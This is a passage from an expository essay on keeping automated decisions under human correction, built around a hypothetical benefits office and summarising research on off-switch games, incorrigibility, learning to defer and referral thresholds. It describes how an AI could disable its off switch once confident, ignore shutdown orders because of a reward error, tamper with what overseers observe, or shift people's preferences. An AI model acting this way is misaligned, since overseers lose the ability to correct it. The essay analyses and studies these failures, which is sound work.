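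Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and the limit on resources is that their squares can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the objective. With starting values chosen for illustration, optimisation could go like this:

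| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 18 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the true value rises, because revenue is scarce and gaining an extra unit of it requires giving up less than one unit of well-being. After the midpoint, the objective keeps rising while the true value falls below its starting level.

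Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general result of this kind. If two conditions hold, optimising any fixed, incomplete objective will eventually push true value for the person below any given level, however low. The first condition is, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This typically holds when each further unit of an attribute adds less value or uses more resources. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. In the table, the loss stops at 14.1 because pushing diversity below zero would free no more resources.

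The theorem also helps define a closed domain. The harm doesn't follow if the objective omits nothing, if the omitted attributes can't fall far, or if the robot can't affect them. When the robot leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, a suitably chosen objective rises only when the true value rises. The pension-age check comes close to this.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to an assessor that only sorts claims, because such an assessor isn't optimising anything. The theorem becomes relevant when the office tunes another program to a score. For example, the office might reward a program for reducing overpayments and staff time per claim, but leave out the effort it demands of claimants. The program could then ask for one more document at every stage. Some eligible people would give up, and both measures would improve. The theorem doesn't establish how soon such harm outweighs the benefit,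 so an office that stops optimising early may never see a loss.

### Correction at intervals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study a remedy that lets the person intervene at regular intervals. At each review, the person looks at the state of the world and either gives the robot a new objective or switches it off.

Reviews alone guarantee nothing, because the robot might lose an enormous amount of diversity for a little revenue before the first one. Someone who wanted protection against the worst case would have to switch the robot off immediately.

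Two further assumptions make reviews useful. The robot must waste nothing, taking from the omitted attributes only what it needs to increase the named ones, and it must change the world slowly compared with the time between reviews. The person can then name the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use, and change the list before the robot takes too much from the omitted ones.

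In the recommendation example, suppose the person can name only one attribute at a time and starts with revenue. The robot might raise revenue from 1 to 3.6 by cutting diversity from 5 to 3.6, which increases the true value from 18 to 19.2. The guarantee ends there, because any further trade between the two would lower the true value. Now suppose the person can name two attributes and the robot can leave the others untouched. The person names revenue and well-being, the scarcest and most plentiful attributes. The best trade between them is 5 each, which gives a true value of 20, the maximum.

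This supports the claim that correction can succeed where a fixed objective fails, but the conditions are demanding. The benefits office makes 184,000 decisions a month that no caseworker reads, so a monthly review may not be frequent enough. In the model, the person also sees the whole state of the world and knows exactly what they want. The robot must not hinder the person from changing its objective, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call key to their solution.

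### A machine that is uncertain what people want

A rival proposal is to build the willingness to accept correction into the machine's goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL; Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants. The person knows the reward function, while the robot starts with a probability for each possible one and updates them as it observes what the person does.

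The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach. In one example, a person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. If she considered only her own two items, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would learn that she prefers paperclips, but not that her preference is slight, and would probably make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth only 1, but a robot that infers she is nearly indifferent will make 50 of each, worth 50.

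Computing good strategies for such games is hard. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a faster method that also works when the person isn't perfectly rational.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) used the idea to study whether a machine would let someone stop it. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. A rational person switches it off only when the action would be harmful. Since the robot's goal is to do what is good for the person, it has no reason to prevent the shutdown.

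A simplified calculation shows how strong the incentive is. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise.

- Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a faultless person is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person stops every harmful action.
- Deferring to a person who errs with probability e is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e, because the person blocks some good actions and allows some harmful ones.

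Deferring is therefore better as long as e is below 0.4. If the robot is instead 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10e, so deferring is better only if e is below 0.01. A caseworker who errs on 5% of cases would be worth asking in the first situation but not in the second. As with referrals, asking helps only if the person is more likely to be right than the machine.

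The second calculation also shows how little a confident robot gains by asking. Even a faultless person adds only 0.1, so asking would be a net loss if the time or delay involved subtracted more than that. The original game assumes that asking subtracts nothing.

People's errors in that game are also more realistic than a constant e, since they are more likely to err when little is at stake. If the robot's estimate of the action's value has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

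Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. E[π′] measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the real value of the action. So the incentive rises with the robot's uncertainty and the quality of the person's judgment, and falls as the expected benefit or harm grows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

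A designer can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because the robot would then propose poor actions. In simulations, the loss from this was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. But *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person is boundedly rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

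These results are about agents that choose whatever has the highest expected value. The benefits office's assessor uses a fixed threshold to decide which claims to refer, whether or not referral has the highest expected value. But an office that replaced the threshold with an agent pursuing good outcomes would have to consider these results.

### Fully updated deference

The best-known objection is that the machine's uncertainty shrinks as it learns. It comes from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as a response to the AI safety centre led by Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper. A machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them correct it, but it may do even better by learning everything it can from observing them. Once it has "fully updated" on this evidence,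 people can tell it nothing more about their preferences, and it no longer has a reason to defer to them.

In the calculation above, this is the move from 60% to 99% certainty. The machine can also learn from other sources. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot might then disable its off switch, gather the information elsewhere and decide for itself.

Defenders of the proposal can reply that a machine no longer needs correction once it has correctly learned what people want. But an off switch is mainly for machines that are wrong, and a machine that is 99% confident in a wrong conclusion has as little reason to defer as one that is right. The objection is therefore strongest when the machine could learn the wrong thing in a way that more evidence doesn't correct.

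Another reply is that learning never finishes, because preferences change. CIRL treats them as fixed, but a designer could drop this assumption. Suppose the machine is 99% sure how to decide a certain kind of claim, and assumes a 3% chance each month that the office's criteria change and make its answer wrong. After six months without asking anyone, its confidence should have fallen to about 82%. It would then do better to ask a caseworker who errs on less than 18% of such claims.

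That restores a lasting reason to defer, but only if the assumed rate of change is about right. A machine that greatly underestimated the chance of change would stop asking too soon. The reply therefore makes the machine's initial assumptions even more important.

### When the machine's assumptions are wrong

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers the person's preferences from the orders and acts on those. The second robot does better if the person sometimes gives bad orders and its model of the person is right. It obeys less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that really are best.

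The result changes when the robot's model omits some of the features people care about. In simulations with ten possible actions, a robot with such a model disobeyed more than it should have and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. The benefits office could have this problem with live-in carers. If the machine's model includes the number of residents but not why they are there, the machine treats a caseworker's approval of a claimant with a carer as a mistake and overrules her.

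Irrelevant features had the opposite effect, making the robot more obedient than necessary, but it still learned to do better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest giving the robot too many features rather than too few. They also suggest a trial period (ten orders in their simulation) in which the robot always obeys and checks how well its model explains the orders. If the fit is poor, the robot keeps obeying.

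Carey (2017) shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a programming error can remove the incentive to accept correction. In his example, a safe action is worth 1. A risky one is worth 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it counts the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. It takes the risky action whatever the person tells it and ignores an instruction to shut down. In 5% of all cases this leads to the loss of 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Even if the other robots always choose the better action, the overall average is about −1.

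An obvious fix is to program the robot to shut down on command, whatever it calculates to be best. The person can then order the safe action first and a shutdown if the robot disobeys. This gives a value of 1 with a sound robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But it works only if the robot can't avoid the situation in which it would receive the command, because a faulty robot will avoid it if it can.

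Carey then considers changing the robot's rewards. A large reward for shutting down makes even a sound robot shut down, so the robot does nothing useful. A reward that exactly compensates the robot for shutting down works if avoiding the command leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if it leaves the robot even slightly better off.

He also gives a case where a trial period would fail. Suppose the benefits office's software records "refused" and "withdrawn by the claimant" under the same code. During the trial, a machine that predicts this code could match the caseworkers perfectly. Afterwards, it might refuse people who had only withdrawn their claims, and nothing in its data would indicate a mistake.

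Carey invented the errors in his examples, so the examples don't show how likely such failures are. They do show that the proofs about the off switch, like the hope of permanent alignment, depend on someone having specified the important parts correctly. Carey recommends relying on much less, namely a small shutdown module that engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system is faulty. The machine must also have no incentive to remove it.

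Researchers still disagree about what the machine should do. An earlier definition of the shutdown problem required that a machine neither prevent people from pressing its shutdown button nor cause them to press it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the second requirement, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage people to stop it. It also defines the problem for particular circumstances, since the right response to a request may depend on the situation.

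### When the person and the machine know different things

The off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes this assumption and finds that a machine can have a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person who wants the same outcome.

In their example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the machine knows whether the code it has obtained is written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

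| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, she learns nothing about the code from its question. Her best policy is then to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, which gives an average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. They do better if the machine runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. She then knows the code is new whenever the machine asks, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75.

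Giving the person more information can make the machine ask less. In a variant with three system versions, the machine does best to ask about both kinds of code when the person sees only part of the version number. When she sees the full number, the average value rises from 1 to 1.33, but the machine asks about only one kind.

However, if the machine can tell the person everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss. This is a reason for the benefits office to send caseworkers the evidence the assessor used with each referred claim. The model assumes that the person can take in all the evidence without spending any time or effort, which becomes less realistic as the file gets longer.

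*Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which a CIRL agent shuts down when it should. Two of the conditions are that the machine knows what the person has observed and that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown. The first fails if a caseworker has just spoken to the claimant on the phone, and the second may fail if the caseworker makes an ordinary mistake.

### Preferences that the machine can influence

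In all these models, the machine can discover what the person wants but cannot change it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) allows the machine's actions to change what the person wants.

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He objects to the first one and rates it −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. After three, the total is +100. A system that maximises Bob's ratings at the time he gives them will therefore convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead, although he didn't want this at the start.

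Using Bob's initial preferences instead would protect him in this case. But if he already believed in conspiracies, the system would keep him believing in them even if he later began to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Periodic retraining wouldn't necessarily help, because Bob would keep telling the system that he wanted more of the same.

This counts against the correction thesis as well as against fixed assessors. Correction works only if people's later judgments are sound. If the assessor has led caseworkers to distrust seasonal workers, recalibrating it to the caseworkers' latest verdicts makes that bias part of the standard.

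Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, including people's initial preferences, their current ones, their final ones and those they would have had without the system. Each either rewarded the system for influencing people in ways they might not want or made it too cautious to be useful. The most cautious option, which they propose themselves, lets the system act only if the result would be at least as good as doing nothing according to every preference the person could come to have. In Bob's case, the system would never act.

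An office makes a similar choice when it selects reference labels. Frozen anchor labels preserve the initial standard, while recent verdicts follow the current one. If the office asked its caseworkers in December whether they approved of the whole year's decisions, it would be using their final standard. To estimate how the standard would have changed without the machine, it could hide machine verdicts from some caseworkers, though colleagues who see the verdicts could still influence them.

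The danger is greatest when the system is rewarded for changing people. An assessor that only classifies claims may influence caseworkers by accident. But if the office trains a program to word the assessor's explanations so that caseworkers agree more often over the year, the program can score better by changing their minds.

Carroll and colleagues don't conclude that the problem is hopeless. Even without a theory that settles which wishes count, people manage to help friends whose wishes change, and an AI system might also make acceptable compromises. Someone would still have to judge which influence is acceptable, and that judgment can't rest only on preferences the system has shaped.

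### Checking the checkers

Correcting errors requires someone or something to notice them, and that checker can also be wrong. At the benefits office, caseworkers audit the assessor, and the office uses the anchor set to check whether the caseworkers have become stricter. Someone then has to check whether the anchor labels are still right. If every checker needs another checker, the office never reaches one it can trust completely.

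The regress matters less if each check is simpler than what it checks. Engineers may be able to verify Carey's shutdown module because it is small and has only one task. A few lines of code can confirm that every refusal letter contains a reason, but they can't establish whether the reason is correct.

It also helps if the checkers make different mistakes. Suppose audits miss 20% of a certain kind of wrong refusal and appeals miss 30%. If the misses are independent, only 6% escape both. If both kinds of miss come from the same misreading of the manual, as many as 20% can escape. Adding a third checker who learned from the same manual may hardly lower that number.

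In practice, the regress ends with whoever has the authority to decide. A tribunal's ruling settles a benefits dispute because the law makes it final. The ruling may still be mistaken, and a later tribunal or the legislature may change the rule. Correction can therefore continue indefinitely without an infallible checker, but it may not improve the standard.

The hardest cases are ones people can't judge unaided. Suppose a self-employed claimant submits 4,000 transactions from five online platforms. The machine calculates her income in seconds, but a caseworker with twelve minutes can do little more than guess whether the result is right. In the off-switch calculation, a person who guesses is wrong half the time, so deferring is worth 6 − 5 = 1, less than the 2 from acting without asking. The machine would also learn nothing from the caseworker's verdict.

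Garber and colleagues cite two earlier theoretical results about cases where people see only part of a machine's work. Training on human ratings can lead a system to produce work that looks good but has hidden flaws. A machine can also have an incentive to tamper with what people observe, even when it shares their goals.

Another program could summarise the transactions for the caseworker, but her verdict would then depend on the summary, and the office would have one more program to check. She could instead check 20 randomly chosen transactions against the original receipts. If the machine had misread 5% of the 4,000, she would have a 64% chance of finding at least one error. If the claim depended on a single misread transaction, her chance of finding it would be 0.5%.

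## Which decisions should go back to a person

The benefits office uses a confidence threshold to pick the 800 claims a day that its caseworkers decide. Whether these are the right claims depends on what errors and reviews cost, how accurate caseworkers are on each kind of claim, and how reliable the assessor's stated confidence is.

### Chow's rule

The classic referral rule comes from C. K. Chow, who worked on character recognition. His *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) describes how a recognition system can make fewer errors by rejecting some cases. Chow's model assigns one penalty to errors and another to rejections. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* summarises the best strategy as rejecting a case when the expected penalty for classifying it exceeds the penalty for rejecting it.

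At the benefits office, a rejected case goes to a caseworker, who needs time for it and may get it wrong. The cost of a referral is therefore the cost of the review plus the expected cost of a human error, a form that *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) also uses. Suppose an error costs 100 whoever makes it, a review costs 5, and caseworkers err in 6% of cases. If p is the probability that the machine's verdict is right, the office should refer a claim when

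100(1 − p) > 5 + 0.06 × 100 = 11,

which means when p is below 0.89. A claim with p = 0.92 stays with the machine, although a caseworker would be right more often (94%), because the review costs more than the extra accuracy is worth.

One threshold is enough only if all errors cost the same. Suppose a wrong refusal costs 300 and a wrong payment costs 50, and caseworkers err in 6% of cases whichever verdict is right. The same comparison then gives a threshold of about 0.97 for refusals and 0.65 for approvals. The machine should refuse a claim on its own only if the refusal is almost certainly right, but it can approve one on fairly weak evidence.

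### When more claims qualify than people can review

If 15% of claims fell below the single threshold of 0.89, the office would refer 1,500 claims a day to caseworkers who can decide 800, so the queue would grow by 700 a day. After twenty working days, 14,000 claims would be waiting, which is more than 17 days' work.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses this limit as an inequality in which the number of cases times the time per review can't exceed the reviewers' available time. Here the reviews would take 18,000 minutes a day, but the caseworkers have only 9,600. Unless the office hires more caseworkers, some claims will go unreviewed or each will get a less thorough review.

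To compare these options, suppose 8% of claims fall below 0.80, so that a threshold of 0.80 exactly fills the 800 places. The machine is right on 85% of the 700 claims between 0.80 and 0.89. Suppose also that caseworkers who have about six minutes per claim instead of twelve err in 12% of cases. The daily results for the 1,500 doubtful claims are:

| Response | Claims reviewed | Wrong decisions | Total cost |
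|---|---|---|---|
| Hire 18 more caseworkers | 1,500 | 90 | 16,500 |
| Lower the threshold to 0.80 | 800 | 153 | 19,300 |
| Shorten every review | 1,500 | 180 | 22,000 |

Lowering the threshold leads to 63 more wrong decisions a day than hiring does, which leaves the office 2,800 a day worse off even after accounting for the reviews it saves. Shortening the reviews is even worse, unless the caseworkers' error rate stays below about 10%.

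The lower threshold also shows how much another caseworker would save. On a claim with p = 0.80, the machine's expected error cost is 20 and a referral costs 11, including the caseworker's pay, so each additional review saves 9. A new caseworker who decides 40 such claims a day would save about 360 a day.

The office could also vary the threshold with the length of the queue. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) work out the best rule for a system in which every waiting case adds a penalty in each period. Their threshold falls as the backlog grows and is higher when experts work faster.

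Their rule counts the delay that each referral causes for later cases. Suppose an office leaves this out and adds only the claim's own wait, at 2 per day, to the cost of referring it. With a queue of d days, the threshold is 0.89 − 0.02d. The queue stops growing when the threshold reaches 0.80, at 4.5 days or 3,600 waiting claims. Caseworkers then review 800 claims a day, just as they would if the office had set the threshold at 0.80 from the start, but every referred claimant waits 4.5 days for no benefit.

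### When the machine's confidence is wrong

Chow's rule requires the true probability that a verdict is right, but the office has only the assessor's estimate. An assessor is calibrated if its estimates match how often it is right, so that 95% of the verdicts to which it assigns a probability of 0.95 are right.

Suppose the machine estimates a 0.95 chance of being right on each of 1,000 claims a day from seasonal workers, but is right on only 80% of them. All 1,000 are above the threshold, so the machine decides them and makes 200 errors, where caseworkers would have made 60. Compared with sending these claims to caseworkers, the office loses 9 per claim, or 9,000 a day. Meanwhile, caseworkers may be reviewing claims with an accurate estimate of 0.85, where each review saves only 4.

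*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The benefits office could set one for approvals and one for refusals. This would help if the assessor were overconfident mainly when it refuses claims, but it would do little for seasonal workers if the assessor were overconfident about them whatever the verdict.

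Saketos and colleagues tested the effect of miscalibration with two Qwen language models. Each model answered every question 20 times, and its confidence was the share of those answers that matched its final answer. On two sets of maths problems, accuracy generally rose with agreement. On MedMCQA, a set of medical questions, agreement barely predicted accuracy. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%.

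The researchers then simulated a stream of 100,000 questions with a limited expert queue. They measured each rule's extra cost compared with a rule that knew the true accuracy at every level of agreement. On the medical questions, a rule that took the agreement score at face value had 20 to 65 times the extra cost of the best rule that learned from the experts' answers. On the maths problems, that rule was competitive with the researchers' main method.

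The machine's true accuracy is hard to learn during operation because its answers are checked only when the system refers the question to a person. Suppose the office starts to let the machine decide a new kind of claim, on which it is right 80% of the time. The chance that its first five verdicts are all correct is 33%. A rule based on the average so far would then put the accuracy at 100% and stop referring these claims, so the overestimate would never be corrected. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a deliberately low estimate of accuracy, which starts close to zero and rises as evidence accumulates. Their rule therefore refers unfamiliar kinds of case more often until it has enough results.

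The experiment's experts never make mistakes and its queue is simulated, so it doesn't show how much a real office would save. The office's weekly audit of 300 random claims is another way out of the trap. If a tenth of all claims have a reported confidence around 0.95, the audit covers about 30 of them a week. If the true accuracy on those claims is 80%, four weeks of audits would measure it to within about 7 percentage points, which is enough to show that the reported 0.95 is wrong.

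### Learning where a person does better

The caseworkers' 6% error rate is an average, and it can mislead the office as badly as a miscalibrated machine can. Suppose the machine is right on 85% of claims from shared houses and 91% of claims from self-employed people. With a threshold of 0.89, it refers the shared-house claims to caseworkers and decides the self-employed ones itself.

But suppose caseworkers err on 20% of the shared-house claims, because it is hard to tell from a file who lives with whom. A referral then costs 25, while a machine decision costs 15. If they err on only 1% of self-employed claims, because they can phone the accountant, a referral costs 6 and a machine decision costs 9. The threshold would send both kinds of claim to the wrong decision-maker.

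*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced learning to defer, in which the choice to hand a case to a person depends on the person's expected error as well as the program's. The paper's example is a program that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising the kind without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at recognising that kind, the program should decide despite its uncertainty. Chow's rule is the special case in which the person's expected error is the same for every case.

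The experiments used criminal-justice and health data with simulated decision-makers. One decision-maker had information the model lacked but made random errors on a subgroup, such as younger defendants, and was less accurate overall than the model. The system learned to send it fewer cases from that subgroup and more from everyone else. The best combinations of model and decision-maker were more accurate than either alone, so a person who is less accurate on average can still be worth asking.

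Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train the machine's verdicts and the referral rule together. For the benefits office, the model would have three possible outputs: approve, refuse and refer. It divides a total probability of 1 among them, and training minimises

−log P(correct verdict) − c · log P(refer),

where c is 1 if the caseworker decided that claim correctly and 0 if she did not. Training thus always rewards the correct verdict, but it rewards referral only on claims the caseworker gets right.

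Suppose that for a certain kind of claim, approval is right 70% of the time and refusal 30%, and the caseworker decides 90% of these claims correctly. The loss is lowest when the outputs for approval, refusal and referral are in the proportions 0.7 : 0.3 : 0.9, or about 37%, 16% and 47%. Referral has the highest output, so the claim goes to the caseworker. Mozannar and Sontag prove that this training ideally leads to the rule already given for equally serious errors, under which the decision goes to whoever is more likely to be right. They note that a fixed cost per review can be added.

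The office could instead train the assessor alone, estimate separately how often caseworkers are right, and compare the two estimates. Mozannar and Sontag explain why this can fail. A simple model that can't learn every kind of claim may end up mediocre at all of them. If it is trained together with the referral rule, the claims that caseworkers handle well can go to them, and the model can specialise in the rest.

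In one experiment, a simulated expert recognised five of ten kinds of picture perfectly and guessed at the others. With only 2,000 training examples, the combined system was 70% accurate with joint training and 62% accurate with separate estimates. On tweets that might contain hate speech, the two methods differed little (92.9% and 92.4% with one of the simulated experts).

On the tweets, overall accuracy also hid a difference in errors between groups. The classifier alone wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English at a rate 23 percentage points higher than other tweets. For a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups, the gap was 3 points. When the researchers combined the two using separate estimates, the gap grew to 45 points. Joint training did not significantly reduce it. The benefits office would therefore have to check errors by group for the machine and caseworkers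 working together, because good results from each separately don't guarantee a good combined result.

Learning to defer also needs data that the office mostly lacks. To find out where caseworkers err, the office has to compare their verdicts with more reliable ones. If it uses the caseworkers' own verdicts as reference labels, they will appear to make no errors in the training data, and the model will learn to refer too many cases to them. Considered verdicts from three caseworkers and a supervisor would solve this, but 500 of them would take 125 caseworker-days.

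### When the person's accuracy changes

Even a carefully trained referral rule can become wrong within a day, because the accuracy of the people it refers cases to can change. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly recognised fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) uses figures from another study, in which the share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 78% to 66% over 100 continuous readings.

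If the caseworkers' error rate rises from 6% to 12% during the day, the cost of a referral rises from 11 to 17 and the threshold falls from 0.89 to 0.83. The machine should then decide more claims itself, although it is no more accurate than before.

Mou and colleagues train a referral rule that uses a case's position in the working session and the person's recent results. They tested it on pictures, with simulated experts whose accuracy curves followed those of three real annotators. It raised the combined system's accuracy by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points over a fixed rule. Replaying the annotators' real answers gave similar gains, though the smallest could not be distinguished from zero.

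Most of this gain came from the time pattern the rule had learned in training. Without feedback on recent results, accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when the expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly. In a second test, on chest X-rays, the researchers exaggerated the fatigue pattern to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the improvement would probably be smaller in a hospital.

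A rule of this kind can also keep bypassing a tired caseworker after she has recovered, because it measures her accuracy only on the cases it refers to her. Mou and colleagues suggest occasional referrals to check. They also warn that managers could use records of each person's accuracy to monitor staff, and that if the machine's judgment is wrong, letting it take over more cases reduces human oversight. The benefits office might do better to schedule breaks. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses the related problem in which both the available people and their expertise change.

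### A guarantee of agreement with people

An office could set the threshold to meet a target, such as 90% agreement with people on the cases the machine decides, instead of quantifying the harm from errors. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) introduces a way to do this for LLM judges that choose the better of two texts.

Using a model's confidence to decide which judgments go back to a person first required a better measure of that confidence. On one set of chatbot answers, the probability GPT-4 Turbo assigned to its own verdicts differed from its rate of agreement with people by an average of 22 percentage points, mostly because it was too high. Asking the model to state its confidence worked no better.

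Their alternative, called Simulated Annotators, gives the judge a few examples of one person's past choices and has it predict that person's choice between the two new texts. It does this for several people, typically five, and averages the probabilities. If the predictions for text A are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the judge chooses A with a confidence of 0.7. The method reduced the average gap from 22 points to 10.

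The simulation may matter less than the method's name suggests. When the researchers replaced the people's choices in the examples with random ones, the gap was still only 11 points. Most of the improvement on these answers therefore seems to come from asking the judge repeatedly with different examples, although real choices helped a little more.

To set the threshold, Jung and colleagues collect a calibration set of about 500 pairs that people have already judged. They start with a very high threshold and lower it in small steps. At each step, they calculate an upper limit for the true rate of disagreement, allowing for chance. Suppose the target is at most 10% disagreement. At one threshold, the judge decides 200 of the pairs and disagrees with people on 12. The measured rate is 6%, and the upper limit, at 90% confidence, is about 9%, so the threshold can fall further. At a lower threshold,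 the judge decides 250 pairs and disagrees on 20. The measured rate of 8% still meets the target, but the upper limit is nearly 11%, so the procedure stops and keeps the last threshold that passed.

The method guarantees, with a chosen probability such as 90%, that the resulting threshold meets the target on new cases. In tests on Chatbot Arena data with a target of 85% agreement, the threshold met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits. A threshold chosen for GPT-4 from the measured agreement rate alone met it in only 54%.

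The target also determines how many cases the judges can decide. With a target of 85% agreement, they decided 63% of the Chatbot Arena pairs. With a target of 90% on a set of text summaries, they decided 56%. GPT-4 agreed with people on about 78% of the Chatbot Arena pairs when it had to decide them all.

"Escalate" in the title means passing a case to a stronger and more expensive model. If the strongest model isn't confident enough either, the case stays undecided, and the method doesn't pass it to a person. At the benefits office, a coverage of 63% would leave 3,700 undecided claims a day for 800 places. People also disagreed more about the pairs the judges left undecided. On average, 82% of raters chose the majority answer for those pairs, compared with 90% for the others. One caseworker could decide such a case, but a colleague might well decide it differently.

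The guarantee depends on new cases coming from the same distribution as the calibration set. Suppose the machine agrees with caseworkers on 91% of the claims it decides. Then couriers begin to apply and soon make up a tenth of these claims. If the machine agrees with caseworkers on only half of the couriers' claims, overall agreement falls to 87%, below a target of 90%, while the threshold and the reported confidence stay the same. A new version of the model or a revised human standard would also invalidate the calibration.

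Jung and colleagues tested their method on a changed set of cases by calibrating it on answers from some chatbots and applying it to answers from others. It still met each target in more than 90% of runs. The change was mild, because the answers came from the same website and the people's standard stayed the same. The method can therefore tolerate some change, but its mathematical guarantee doesn't cover such changes. The benefits office could renew the guarantee by recalibrating on recent random audits, though it would apply only to claims like those in the audits. It would also cover only average agreement, so agreement could be far lower for a small group of claimants.

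### Decisions reserved for people

All these rules let the machine make more decisions as it becomes more accurate. An office can instead reserve certain kinds of decisions for people, however accurate the machine is.

Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, call such points "non-delegable junctures". A step is non-delegable if people's authority over the method determines whether it has been done properly. They develop the idea for qualitative content analysis, in which researchers sort passages of text into categories. People must decide which background knowledge applies, approve or reject each proposed category, and discuss the finished set with others in the field. The software can suggest categories but can't apply them until there is a record that people have validated them.

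This argument applies to the question of whether a live-in carer counts as a resident. Until the office settles that question, there is no correct answer for a program to predict. A program might predict the staff's decision with 99% accuracy, but someone with the authority to set the standard would still have to adopt the answer. If the program's predictions became the rule, nobody would have considered whether that rule served the purpose of the supplement.

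A reserved decision also reaches a person whether or not the machine's confidence is accurate. Lehle and Kaesmayr point to decades of research in which people monitored automation less closely as it became more reliable. They conclude that a process should have fixed points where it can't continue without a person. Their paper is conceptual, and they have not tested whether the design improves anyone's work.

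Rules based on uncertainty are easiest to justify for ordinary claims under a settled standard. Caseworkers have limited time, and confirming verdicts that are almost certainly right leaves them less of it for claims the machine may get wrong. If the machine is right on 98% of some kind of claim and caseworkers are right on 94%, reserving those claims for people adds four wrong decisions per hundred. Claimants would need to get something in return, such as a chance to explain circumstances that the form doesn't cover.

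The office could reserve all refusals for caseworkers. At the rates in its sample of 1,000 claims, this would use 600 of the 800 daily reviews and prevent 200 wrong refusals a day, if caseworkers' verdicts are the standard. It would not catch wrong payments, but the office could use the remaining 200 reviews for the approvals where review is worth most.

At this level of accuracy, only two-thirds of the machine's refusals are right, so Chow's rule would also send most of them to caseworkers, provided the machine's confidence was calibrated. If the machine improves until 97% of its refusals are right, Chow's rule with both kinds of error weighted equally would leave most of them to the machine, while a reservation would still send every one to a person. An office that adopted the reservation only to reduce errors would then drop it, but an office that thinks people should get a human decision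 before losing money they depend on would keep it, because greater accuracy doesn't address that concern.

Reserving a kind of decision for a person works best when a simple check can identify it. Software can hold every refusal until a caseworker has signed it. A claim that raises a new question about what "alone" means is harder to catch, because it may look like any other. If the office has the assessor look for these claims, it is relying on the assessor's judgment again, and the assessor may confidently refuse the first claimant with a live-in carer without flagging the new question.

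## What the machine should do while it waits for a person

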